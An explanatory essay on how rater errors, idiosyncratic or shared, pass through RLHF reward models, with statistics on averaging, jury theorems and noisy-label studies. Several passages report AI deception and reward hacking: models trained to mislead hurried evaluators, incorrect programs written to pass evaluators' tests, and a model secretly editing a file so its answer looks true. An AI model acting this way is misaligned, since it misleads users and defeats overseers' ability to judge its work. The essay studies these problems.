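# Individual rater errors and errors shared across training text

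## Human ratings, training text and rewards from inside a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained partly on human judgments. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those. Sometimes people prefer a wrong answer, and the model can learn the error. One proposed remedy takes the training signal from concepts, such as truth, that the model formed while learning from an enormous body of text. Millions of people wrote that text, and the hope is that their individual mistakes cancel out. That depends on which people share a given mistake.

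### How ratings train a model

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard method. Developers start with a model that can already respond to a user's question. They then collect comparisons from raters, who are people paid or asked to judge a model's outputs. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that scores any new answer. In the last stage, the first model (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score higher.

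Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ across the comparisons. If three out of four raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is $\ln 3$, about 1.1, in A's favour. The gap is the same whether A is right or wrong, because the formula includes no information about truth except the raters' choices. Lambert points out that a rater only has to prefer one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

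RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. AI judges also make many of the comparisons that people used to make, for less than a cent each instead of a dollar or more. Ratings matter most where answers can't be checked cheaply, as in medical advice.

### Why predictable errors are worse than random ones

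Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the best-known statement of the problem in 2022, in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A learner could do no better than ignore random errors, but it can fit the ratings more closely by predicting regular ones. The most accurate model of the ratings therefore predicts the raters' mistakes too, including the high scores they give to outputs that fool them, and a better learner reproduces those mistakes more exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful system which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them.

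In a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly off, in a known direction, would be a catastrophe. Wentworth answered that "bias" is a misleading word here. He said a reward model that was slightly off everywhere would be fine, but human ratings are wildly off in some regions, and a system that searches hard for high scores will end up there. His example is a day at a theme park, where queues take up 95% of the time but perhaps 30% of what a visitor remembers, so the visitor's rating afterwards is a poor guide to how the day felt.

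Wentworth also notes that item 20 describes what follows if a system optimises hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. Tyre suggests that the problem would disappear if raters were omniscient. Wentworth roughly agrees, but adds that a system could still come to pursue the ratings themselves. The danger in item 20 therefore comes from the gap between what raters say and what a fully informed person would say.

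The forecast of human extinction concerns systems much stronger than those most RLHF has trained, but the claim about copying errors doesn't depend on such systems. Lambert lists several rater tendencies that reach the finished model, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's own views. The same book gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback has little noise and much bias. The rule compares the two sources of labels, so it is consistent with human raters having some bias. It suggests that developers who replace human raters with AI judges may get more consistent labels but still have systematic errors.

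### What a model learns from text

A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the writer's actual continuation more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the datasets as immense collections of examples from across the internet, which developers filter to remove duplicates and harmful material.

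A model that has only been pretrained imitates documents. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties, as a badly scraped web page might. The correct name appears because writers supplied it. The training objective distinguishes the name from the text that followed only by how well each piece of text predicts the next.

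To make its predictions, the network turns each passage into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, some of which carry information about what the passage means. Researchers read that information with a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers as input and estimates whether a concept applies. The simplest probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of numbers and the researchers fit only $w$ and $b$. If a well-calibrated probe for truth gives a set of sentences a score of 0.9, about nine in ten of them are true by the standard of whoever labelled its training examples.

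A representation reward is a training reward that developers compute from such a readout instead of directly from a rating. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used one to train a model to correct its own factual errors. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other versions, including a method that finds answers to yes-or-no questions in a model's activity without any labels.

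A standard reward model is built much like a probe. It is a language model with a small linear layer on top that converts the final internal state into a score. Developers usually retrain the underlying language model on the ratings when they fit a reward model, whereas to fit a probe they leave the pretrained network unchanged and adjust only the small readout. Prasad and colleagues count this as an advantage of probes, since a large, flexible reward model can match a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail badly on new cases. A small probe has fewer ways to go wrong because it can use only concepts the network already represents.

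Prasad and colleagues expect models to contain good concepts because a model that learns its data well should come to represent the hidden factors that produced the data. They also cite findings that models can carry usable information about a concept internally even when their written answers about it are wrong. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) made a broader version of the argument. Networks trained only to predict often contain a simple internal marker for "tree", sometimes a single unit, without being trained to have one. Wentworth's explanation is that the concept of a tree summarises the details that matter for predicting anything further away. Human values might have a simple marker for similar reasons, in which case noisy ratings would only need to point to a concept the model already had, rather than define what people want.

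Wentworth put about a 70% chance on prediction-trained systems forming such a marker for human values. If they do, Wentworth gave only a 10 to 20% chance that further training on human feedback would latch on to it, and put the chance of the whole route working at around 10%. The labels have to be good enough to pick out the right concept but not so good that they reveal the rating process itself, and Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

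A related but separate hope is that individual writers' mistakes cancel out across the training text. One writer misremembers the dose of a drug, another mistypes it, and thousands get it right. A model that learned from all of them should have a more accurate concept of the correct dose than any one writer, and perhaps than a few dozen raters.

### Raters and writers are different people

Pretraining does not average out the raters' errors, because their labels make up at most a tiny share of the training text (some public rating datasets may appear in it). A developer who takes a reward from a pretrained concept relies on the people who wrote that text instead of the raters, and both groups are fallible. This can remove mistakes that raters make and writers do not, but it can also introduce mistakes that the writers share, which do not cancel however many writers there are.

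*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, gives some evidence of how far apart the two groups can be. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched those of 60 demographic groups, with 1 being a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pretrained, scored 0.801 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.777 for people with incomes of $100,000 or more. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback, and that model matched the higher-income group more closely, at 0.708 compared with 0.692 for the lower-income group.

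These gaps are small, but all four models without feedback training leaned toward lower-income and politically moderate respondents, as one might expect of models trained on similar snapshots of the internet. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer overall to liberal, educated and well-off respondents. This roughly matches the raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65.

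The link to the raters is only suggestive. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI had not published the data behind its production models, and AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the pattern of the untuned ones. The models are also several generations old. Opinion survey questions have no correct answers, so the comparison cannot show which group makes more mistakes. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat "the humans in the training data" as a single group.

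### Three kinds of error

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The combination is dangerous, but the chatbot replies fluently and without hedging that it is safe, and a rater approves the reply.

A tired rater may skim a response and make a mistake that any colleague would have caught. This is an idiosyncratic error, one that a person makes independently of other people's errors. Writers make them too, as when someone mistypes a dose in a forum post.

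Or perhaps the whole team has only two minutes for each answer, no reference book and instructions that favour clear, helpful replies. The confident tone persuades nearly all of them. This is a rater-shared error, meaning that most raters make the same mistake on the same item. Hiring more people to work under the same conditions would produce more approvals. But the leaflet in the medicine box and the pharmacology textbooks state the danger plainly, so a model that learned from those texts had the correct answer in its training data.

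Now suppose that nobody has discovered the interaction, and leaflets, textbooks and health websites all say that the combination is safe. This is a text-shared error, a mistake made by most or all of the people who write about the subject. The raters will probably make it too, even with a week to check in a library, because the books there contain the same error. If instead patients' forums mostly call the combination safe and textbooks mostly warn against it, whether the error counts as text-shared depends on whose writing, and how much of it, shapes what the model learns.

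In all of these situations, the record shows only that a wrong answer was approved. Even a unanimous panel of raters would not show whether the people who wrote the training text had made the same mistake. The word "systematic" in item 20 does not settle this either, because Yudkowsky is writing about raters and does not say what anyone else believes. A reader who commented on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue gave an example that could be either a rater error or a shared one. Asked the highest cost worth paying to save one child from leukaemia, most people will say that no cost is too high, although no society could act on that answer. People say this to survey-takers and presumably write it too, in which case the error could also appear in training text.

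A description of an error as shared is incomplete unless it says who shares it. This also applies to errors made by whoever labels the examples for a probe. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model with access to web search, for this labeling instead of human raters. Such a grader could look up the leaflet that the hurried raters never opened. But if the leaflet is wrong, the grader has little else to rely on, because it learned from the same writers whose pages it is searching.

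## When averaging removes errors

Suppose a company asks raters to score the chatbot's answer about the two medicines from 0 to 10 for accuracy. The answer is dangerously wrong and deserves a 1, but the raters' scores scatter around 7 with a standard deviation of 2. Hiring more raters will reduce the random variation in the average score, but the average will still be about 6 points too high.

Let $X$ be one rater's score, $\theta$ the score the answer deserves, and $\mu$ the average score over all the raters who might have judged it. The expected squared error of one score splits into two parts:

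$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = (\mu-\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

This follows from writing $X-\theta$ as $(X-\mu)+(\mu-\theta)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $X-\mu$ averages to zero. Statisticians call $\mu-\theta$ the bias. In the example the squared bias is 36 and the variance is 4, for a total of 40.

If the company instead takes the mean of $n$ independent scores, $\mu$ stays the same and the variance falls to $\mathrm{Var}(X)/n$. With 100 raters, the expected squared error falls from 40 to 36.04. Averaging reduces the part due to individual raters' errors from 4 to 0.04. The remaining 36 comes from errors the raters share.

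### Panels that share some of their errors

Most panels share some errors and not others, so it helps to have a formula for the cases in between. Take a large set of answers. Let each judge's error have variance $s^2$ across the set, and let any two judges' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the panel's mean error adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2\right] = s^2\left[\frac{1-r}{n} + r\right]$$

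A larger panel shrinks only the $(1-r)/n$ term. A panel of independent judges would have variance $s^2/n$, so one can ask how many independent judges would do as well as the real panel. Setting the two variances equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.1$, 10 judges count as about 5 independent ones, 100 as about 9, and 1,000 as 9.9. No number of judges counts as more than $1/r$, which here is 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived similar limits for a broader class of estimates and also found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

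The correlation here and the bias in the medicine example can be the same mistake. When the whole panel scores an answer too high, the panel is biased on that answer. If this bias varies across answers, it appears as correlation, because the judges err in the same direction on the same answers. But $r$ does not capture a shared error that is constant across answers, because correlation measures departures from each judge's own average. A panel that scores every answer two points too high could have $r = 0$, and averaging would not remove those two points.

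Researchers have recently measured $r$ for panels of AI judges, which are easy to run on thousands of items with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would raise that to at most about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

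Kohli estimates that panels of ten people on the same items would count as 4 to 5.8 independent judges, which is better than the models. But the estimate leaves out the errors that matter most here, those that most people make, because the "correct" answer to each item was the majority label of 100 human annotators.

The effective number measures how redundant a panel is, but it is a poor guide to which panel is most accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different companies, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The three models' majority vote still picked the better answer 93.3% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven models equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judge configurations counted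 as only about 2.6 votes but still did better than any of its members alone.

### Votes

Raters who choose between two answers are voting, and the classic result about votes is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability $p$, greater than one half. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

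When each voter is right more often than not, the chance of a correct majority rises quickly with the number of voters. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it less accurate. Voting therefore amplifies the typical voter's tendency to be right or wrong on a given question.

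With more than two options, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. List and Goodin prove that if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option becomes almost certain to get the most votes as the number of voters grows. In one of their cases, each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the right option and chances of 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% of choosing the four wrong ones. The right option gets the most votes 81% of the time with 101 voters and 98% of the time with 301, although about 70% of the votes are wrong.

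Taking the most common answer works well for a question such as the correct dose of a drug when people who misremember the dose do so in different ways. If their mistakes converge, the most common answer can be wrong. For example, if 30% of people give the right dose and 40% give the dose from a superseded guideline, the old dose wins, and adding more voters makes that result more certain.

The independence assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Raters who never meet or see one another's choices can still fail to be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts or even a hot room push voters toward the same answer. For a team of raters, common causes include identical instructions and a limit of two minutes per answer.

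*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines the case where the common cause is the evidence itself. Condorcet's model treats each vote as a separate signal about the truth, whereas in this model the truth produces one body of evidence that every juror reads. Each juror is more likely than not to read it as an ideal observer would, and the jurors misread it independently. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal reading. That reading can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

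If the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, a very large jury is right in about 90% of cases. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and the evidence is equally reliable in both cases, even a unanimous "guilty" from an unlimited number of jurors brings the probability of guilt to only 90%, so a court that required 95% could never convict.

The raters with no reference book rely mostly on the same evidence, the chatbot's answer. Adding raters shows more reliably how convincing that answer is, but adds no new information about the medicines. The training text contains evidence these raters lack, the leaflet and the textbooks, which is a much better reason to consult it than the number of people who wrote it.

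### Fitting a network to noisy labels

Developers rarely collect 100 ratings of the same answer, and they often have only one label for each comparison. Fitting the reward model still averages across the labels, because one set of parameters has to account for all of them. If 80% of the comparisons between a sourced and an unsourced claim favour the sourced one, the fit improves when the model scores sourced claims higher, and the other 20% mostly cancel out against some of the 80%.

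In a Bradley–Terry model, random label flips shrink the fitted gap between two answers' scores, but the better answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If each label is flipped at random with probability 0.2, the share preferring A becomes $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, and the fitted gap drops to about 1.0.

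The best-known demonstration that neural networks can learn from noisy labels comes from image recognition. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best network still recognised 91% of new digits after training with 100 random labels for every correct one.

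A random label is right a tenth of the time, so out of every 101 labels, about 11 were correct and about 10 went to each of the nine wrong digits. The network could learn from the correct digit's small lead by combining it across thousands of images. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that in each training step the adjustments from random labels "roughly cancel out", while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, networks tolerated more noise when each step averaged over more images.

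Real mistakes are less evenly spread, and in a further experiment the researchers made some wrong digits more common than others. They used 20 noisy labels for every correct one and gradually raised the share of the most common wrong digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the correct digit was even slightly more common than any wrong one. When the most common wrong digit became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from near 90% to roughly 50%, about what choosing between the two at random would give. They didn't test cases where the wrong digit was more common than the correct one.

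### The dispute over item 20

Participants on an online forum disagreed about whether this experiment counts against item 20, Yudkowsky's claim that a good learner will reproduce raters' predictable errors. One thought it did, because giving an image a particular wrong label much of the time, though less often than the right one, is a regular and easily described error. On this view, if networks copied such errors, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the errors became more frequent, but it barely changed.

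Another participant replied that the network had probably learned the errors, but that the scoring hid them. If 20% of the ones are labeled 7, a network trained to predict labels should give 7 a probability of about 20% when shown a one. The test counts only the most probable answer, which is still 1. If this explanation is right, accuracy should stay flat until the wrong label is as common as the correct one, drop to about half at that point, and approach zero once the wrong label is more common. The same participant thought the experiment had little bearing on item 20.

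A third pointed out a problem with this account. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, accuracy fell well before any wrong label became as common as the right one, which should not happen with a pure vote. The likely reason is limited data, because a narrow lead takes many votes to detect, as in List and Goodin's calculations. Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% on MNIST when there were 10 noisy labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. When the researchers simulated averaging over unlimited data at every step, accuracy no longer fell as noise rose.

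The voting account seems right about the main pattern. The experiment shows that a network can recover the right answer if that answer is the most common label for that kind of case. Item 20 is about cases where it isn't, and the experiment doesn't extend to those.

Rater errors may matter more in RLHF than the flat part of the curve suggests, because a classifier is scored on its top answer, whereas a policy learns from the size of the reward. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a plainly wrong one, but only 60% prefer it to a confident wrong one. The majority is right in both cases, but in Bradley–Terry scores the plainly wrong answer is 2.9 below the correct one and the confident wrong answer is only 0.4 below. A policy that can't find the correct answer will therefore get a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a plainly wrong one. So an error made by a minority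 of raters can still change what a model learns, even though it won't make the wrong answer score higher than the right one.

### Noise in preference data

Rolnick and colleagues worked with pictures of digits, but more recent work finds a similar tolerance of random errors in reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports RewardBench scores for reward models trained with a share of their labels replaced at random. RewardBench checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing gets about 50%. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, the model scored 80.4%, close to its result without added noise. It scored 75.7% with half of the labels corrupted and 53.2% with all of them corrupted.

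This is direct evidence that ordinary reward models remove a good deal of idiosyncratic error. It provides little evidence about errors shared across raters, because of how researchers create the noise. They usually pick a fixed fraction of comparisons at random and swap the preferred and rejected answers, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does. These errors are unrelated to the answers' content, so they contain no pattern for the model to learn.

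Human error rates depend on the answers being compared. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that they differ substantially from one comparison to the next, and that training directly on such labels biases the reward model. For example, two datasets could each have 20% of their labels wrong. In the first, every comparison has a 20% chance of a wrong label, and with enough data a reward model could get every comparison right. In the second, raters are right 85% of the time on nine-tenths of the comparisons, but only 35% of the time on the remaining tenth, where the wrong answer sounds more confident. A reward model that averaged these labels perfectly would be wrong on that entire tenth. It would be more accurate than any single rater (90% against 80%), but its mistakes would also be more consistent, which makes them easier for a policy to exploit.

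An overall noise rate is therefore a poor guide to how much error averaging can remove, and published rates vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in three public datasets of human preferences at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. Differences in what counts as noise probably explain some of the spread.

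A disagreement rate above 50% is more informative, because random guessing can't easily produce one. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human judgments of a simulated robot hand with the reward programmed for the task, and found that they disagreed in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. If those samples are large enough to trust, the people were consistently judging by something other than the programmed reward, and collecting more of the same judgments would not have brought the overall result closer to it.

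Reward models don't always average out errors as well as they could. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, they tend to memorise erroneous labels. A small probe is less flexible, so it may remove scattered mistakes with fewer labels, but developers could also remove them with more ratings or a better-regularised reward model. Since ordinary reward models already cancel the mistakes of individual raters, the case for a representation reward has to rest on the mistakes that most raters share.

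## Which mistakes raters make alone and which they share

Fatigue, time pressure and missing expertise are the usual explanations for raters' mistakes. Errors from fatigue are mostly random, so more ratings would remove most of them and leave a representation reward little to correct. Time pressure and missing expertise can cause shared errors, though people tend to assume that these errors are random too. Hurried raters may all use the same shortcut, and raters who lack a fact may all rely on the same misleading cue.

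### Fatigue

Tiredness can make a rater worse at telling good items from bad ones, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. It can also change how much evidence the rater needs before calling an item bad, which they call a shift in criterion. Lost sensitivity mostly adds random error, but if every rater's criterion shifts the same way, their errors will shift in the same direction too.

As a session goes on, raters can become less sensitive, or they can shift their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a signal. In a laboratory task lasting about 24 minutes, *Mental Fatigue Modulates Dynamic Adaptation to Perceptual Demand in Speeded Detection* found that people's sensitivity fell, especially for faint signals, while their criterion stayed about the same. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues,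 2024), a much larger study of experts at work, found the reverse in breast scans from just over a million women. Two specialists from a pool of 360 read each woman's scans. The specialists recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th woman without a break. They still caught about the same share of cancers, so most of the recalls they dropped were false alarms.

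The most likely explanation is that the longer specialists work, the more evidence they want before recalling someone. The drift made them more accurate here, but it could do harm elsewhere. The same paper cites a Norwegian study in which correct recalls also fell, by about 5% over the first 100 cases. A chatbot rater who drifted like this would approve more answers late in a session, including some wrong ones.

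A drift that affects every rater produces shared mistakes only if it affects them on the same items. The trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* explains that both readers in English breast screening normally worked through a batch in the same order, so any lapse late in the batch would in principle affect both readings of the same woman's scans. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a different order for the second reader and found no significant difference. Cancer was found in 0.88% of women with the different order and 0.87% with the same order. This fits the later finding that long sessions did not reduce the share of cancers caught, so a new order had little to improve.

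Changing the order should help more when one item affects the rating of the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found such effects in three crowdsourced datasets. If every rater sees the answer about the two medicines right after the same terrible answer, they may all score it too generously. If each rater sees the answers in a different order, these effects affect different answers and mostly average out.

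Fatigue can also build up over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop paying attention. Working speed had no clear relation to agreement.

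The drop in agreement suggests that much of the new error was scattered, since the three annotators should have kept agreeing if they had all drifted in the same direction at the same time. Fatigue may not be the whole cause, because the later batches coincided with university deadlines and the three often labelled the same tweet days or weeks apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels to check against. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, a study of test scoring, measured accuracy and found evening-shift raters slightly less accurate than day-shift ones, though the evening raters also had less practice because their shifts were shorter.

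### Time limits

A rater who is short of time has to replace a full check with a quicker one. Raters with the same time limit and tools are likely to choose similar quick checks, and an answer that passes one will then pass most of the others.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment with hurried evaluators, compared how well people judged small language models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid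 more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

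The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. The last column shows that a few gullible evaluators don't account for the increase. The column doesn't prove that evaluators were wrong about the same outputs, since each evaluator could have become less accurate on different ones.

The programming task gives better evidence of a shared shortcut. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this with a rule that approved any program passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63, so the rule predicted an evaluator almost as well as another evaluator did. After training on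 this rule, the model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test an evaluator thought of, whereas its incorrect programs had typically failed the first test before training. A hundred more student evaluators, given the same ten minutes, would probably have written similar tests.

More time would presumably have helped the evaluators. The correct answers in the reading task came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't have any evaluators judge the models' outputs without one, so their results don't show how much of the error the time limit caused.

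Later work has weakened the experiment as evidence about RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage. The model in training was given only the opening, which was too short to answer 86–88% of the questions, so it could learn to sound right on those questions without being able to learn the correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the reading settings with a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by being persuasive and wrong. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

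The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports that claim with a different setup, in which RLHF raised the share of top evaluator ratings to more than 80% and made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. The criticism weakens Wen and colleagues' finding about the evaluators less, because people working to a time limit approved most of the persuasive wrong answers in the reading task, regardless of how those answers came about.

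Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could catch errors that people missed. The method had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did no better than chance on incorrect programs from their own model. One possible reason is that the model did not represent those programs as wrong. The model was small, and Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short during training.

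### Missing knowledge and confident wording

Raters who don't know a fact lean toward the same wrong answer only if a shared cue pushes them toward it. Suppose 20 of 100 raters know that the two medicines interact and 80 do not. If the 80 guess at random between two answers, about 40 of them pick the right one, which wins by 60 votes to 40. If the chatbot's confident tone leads 70% of the 80 to the wrong answer, only 24 of them pick the right one, which loses by 56 votes to 44. The wrong answer wins once the tone misleads more than 62.5% of the raters who don't know.

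Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording is such a cue. They had several language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions. They added hidden instructions to respond in a particular style, such as authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers then marked whether each of 1,500 outputs contained various kinds of error, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates.

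With no instruction about style, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of outputs and the researchers found them in 20.3%. When the wording was assertive, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. When it was cautious, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore ranked the three styles in the reverse of the researchers' order. The cautious outputs may have had the fewest errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Averaging more judgments like the crowdworkers' would make a developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

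Hosking and colleagues did not confirm this with a larger panel. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, they collected four judgments of each output and used the most common one. If they did the same here, these errors remained even after combining several judgments. The researchers acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased, since they were checking outputs for their own study. That might explain part of a gap this large, but probably not most of it.

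The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. So it's hard to tell whether their errors came from missing knowledge or lack of time. A pharmacist would know about a drug interaction without looking it up, but a layperson with three minutes and no particular reason for suspicion will often trust a confident answer.

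Factual errors also affected the overall scores less than they should have. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered a separate group's quality ratings, and found that refusing to answer lowered them most and factual errors much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although good answers may also strike people as more assertive. A reward model fitted to such scores could easily learn to favour a confident tone.

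### What raters cannot see

Raters with unlimited time and full expertise would still make some errors because they never see the evidence they need. In a 2017 experiment, people gave feedback on video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped it. Anyone watching from the same camera angle could make the same mistake, so adding a second camera would help more than adding a second rater.

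Language models can produce the same situation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a model that answers a user's question and also modifies a file where the user can't see it, so that the answer appears true. The user approves, and training makes the model more likely to do it again.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting such feedback by working out what the evaluator believed. They describe behaviour by a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". Let $\lambda$ be how far each feature was present, $\epsilon$ how far the evaluator believed it was, and $R$ how much the evaluator values each one. The behaviour is worth $\lambda \cdot R$, but the evaluator's feedback is $\epsilon \cdot R$.

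The robot example has one feature, grasping, with a value of 1. The hand did not grasp the ball, so $\lambda = 0$, but the evaluator believed it did, so $\epsilon = 1$ and the feedback is 1. Ordinary training would assign that 1 to holding a hand in front of a ball. A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could instead infer from the same feedback that the evaluator values grasping at 1, and therefore that the behaviour in the video was worth 0.

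This does not always give a unique answer. Suppose the evaluator also cares about leaving the ball undamaged, and in every video believes either that the hand grasped the ball and left it undamaged or that it did neither. We can learn only the sum of the two values from the feedback. If the sum is 1, all of it could come from grasping, or all of it from leaving the ball undamaged. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the videos that their linear span includes every combination of features that can actually occur.

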